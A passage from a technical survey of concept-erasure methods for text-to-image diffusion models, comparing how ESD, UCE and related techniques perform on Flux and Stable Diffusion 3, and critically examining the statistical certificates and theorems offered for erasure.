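Researchers have adapted erasure methods to Flux in several ways. Sun and colleagues edit embedding layers instead of cross-attention. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) changes the values in Flux's joint attention, after finding that swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" switches the animal while swapping the keys has little effect. The representation-misdirection method edits only the CLIP text encoder, which is then used in Flux. This is convenient, but anyone with the weights could put the original encoder back.

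A result for "ESD on Flux" is therefore a result for someone's adaptation of ESD. The most informative comparison is by Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, who tested ESD and UCE on Flux with both narrow and broad targets. The table shows how often a detector found the target:

| Target and prompts | Unedited Flux (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stitch, a cartoon character | 100 | 0 | 0 |
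| Albert Einstein | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Nudity, simple prompts | 77 | 56 | 73 |
| Gore, simple prompts | 100 | 4 | 50 |
| Gore, varied prompts | 83.9 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Both methods remove the character and the physicist almost completely. After erasing Stitch, UCE still draws three other characters (Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy) in 95.3% of images. Erasing broad concepts works much less well. The paper reports that UCE suppressed nudity in 27 of 100 images, but the unedited model left it out of 23, so the edit made a difference of only four images.

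As with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD looks excellent on simple gore prompts, at 4%, but has little effect on more varied ones. Changing the architecture evidently didn't fix the problem with testing by name.

There is less evidence on Stable Diffusion 3. *TILDE* (2026) reports that its method reduced Pikachu to 1% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, with similar effects on other concepts. Grebe and colleagues reduced Stitch to 6% with ESD, but left out UCE because it was hard to adapt. Li and colleagues ran a version of UCE on Stable Diffusion 3, but it barely erased anything.

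Training settings don't necessarily carry over from one model to another. In *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025), the researchers had to shorten training on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which use transformers, to protect other concepts and image quality. Erasure methods can also work less well on some U-Net models. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that ESD and similar methods get noticeably worse on SDXL-Turbo, which has a U-Net but generates an image in one to four steps.

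The biggest gap is in the recovery probes, because Grebe and colleagues didn't test whether their erased concepts could return through other inputs. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) argues that erased Flux models can still hold the concept, and TINA+ recovered an erased concept from PixArt, another transformer. These results suggest that transformers share the basic weakness, but they don't show which erasure methods best resist recovery.

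The probes also need adapting. In Mansi and colleagues' study, one prompt search couldn't run on SDXL-Turbo because the search's code was written for a single text encoder. An embedding search that changes only CLIP's input would leave T5 unexplored, and the noise-based probe needs a sampler that can add noise. If a probe fails for reasons like these, the tester should record "not tested".

### Guarantees and certificates

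Counting the generated images that show the erased concept and reporting an exact confidence interval already gives a modest statistical guarantee, but only for the detector, sampler and prompts that the tester used.

Mansi and colleagues try to certify a whole region of text embeddings around the target. They take prompts about the concept, shift their embeddings along a direction associated with it, and use one classifier to check that the shifted embeddings still express it. The edited model then generates images, and a second classifier looks for the concept in them. With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability $p$ that the concept appears satisfies

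$$p \le \hat p_{\text{text}} + \hat p_{\text{image}} + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of shifted embeddings that the first classifier rejects, which the method cautiously counts as failures of erasure. The share of images with the concept is $\hat p_{\text{image}}$, the two classifiers' error rates are $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$, and $\varepsilon$ adds up the margins for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for each margin $\varepsilon_i$ with failure probability $\delta_i$:

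$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta_i)}{2\varepsilon_i^2}$$

To reach 99% confidence overall, the researchers use 138,156 embeddings and 12,270 images per concept. Their worked example tests an unedited SDXL-Turbo for violent content. The five terms are 26.8%, 15.8%, 13.4%, 13.7% and 4.0%, which add up to a bound of 73.7%.

Only the 15.8% comes from finding the concept in pictures. If the model drew only grey static and the other terms stayed the same, the certified upper bound would still be 57.9%. A high bound can therefore result from leakage or from poor classifiers. The paper treats the gap between its bounds and the success rates of prompt searches as evidence of hidden leakage, but an upper bound is supposed to be higher than the rate it limits.

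The guarantee also depends on the samples being independent. In the main experiments, all the embeddings and images come from 600 prompts, with about 230 embeddings and 20 images per prompt. If results from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, there would be only 600 independent samples, and the total margin would grow from 4 points to about 29.

Even with perfect sampling, the bound would apply to an average over the region. A rare embedding that always produces the concept would hardly change that average, so the certificate doesn't rule one out. This helps explain how prompt searches, which look for exceptional inputs, exceeded the bound in four of 36 comparisons, in one case reaching 50.2% against a bound of 42.7%.

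Other papers offer proofs that rest on stronger assumptions. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) has a "completeness" theorem for a method that subtracts the target from the prompt's embedding. Suppose that $e'$ is the altered embedding and $g(e')$ is how strongly it expresses the concept. Leaving out a small term for failed estimates, the theorem says that

$$g(e') \le \lambda\left(\xi + \delta_{\text{err}}\lVert \Delta \rVert\right)$$

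where $\Delta$ is the direction that the method subtracts, $\delta_{\text{err}}$ limits the error in how much of it to subtract, and $\xi$ limits the error that would remain if that amount were exactly right. The constant $\lambda$ limits how fast $g$ can change.

The proof assumes that $g$ is zero for the same prompt without the target. If $g$ describes the picture, that assumption fails whenever the model adds a church to a wedding scene and the prompt didn't mention one. If $g$ describes only the embedding, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the picture.

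*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) bounds leakage by the error of a discriminator, a network that tries to detect the concept. It also argues that an erased concept can't return in combination with others if the concepts are disentangled. Erasing Van Gogh's style also damages a generator's imitations of other painters, which suggests that concepts often aren't disentangled.

Zhu's audit takes a different approach. It adds a small push $u_t$ to the sampler at each step and looks for the least total effort that makes the edited model draw the target. In theory, that minimum gives the probability of drawing the target without any push:

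$$-\log P(\text{target}) = \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\int \lVert u_t \rVert^2\,dt\right]$$

The score is defined as a minimum over all pushes that always produce the target, but the search may not find the best one. A low score is therefore good evidence that the concept is easy to recover, while a high score may only mean that the search missed a better push. Longer searches cut some scores by 40% or more.

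The scores also can't be read as probabilities. RECE's score for "church" was 279.4, which would mean one church in about $10^{121}$ images, yet Zhu found churches in 7.0% of 1,500 images. Zhu therefore claims only that the scores rank methods correctly. In all 18 comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher score leaked less. However, 11 of those comparisons involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which scores near zero, and only seven compared two methods that edit the model's weights.

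None of these guarantees covers fine-tuning, so none would support a claim that the weights are safe to release. Certified machine unlearning comes closest to supporting the claim that a model is equivalent to one that never trained on the target. It limits the distance between an edited model's weights and those of a model retrained without certain data. Mansi and colleagues say that nobody has yet applied such a certificate to text-to-image generators. It would also require a list of the training pictures to forget, so to erase churches, someone would have to find every picture with a church in it.
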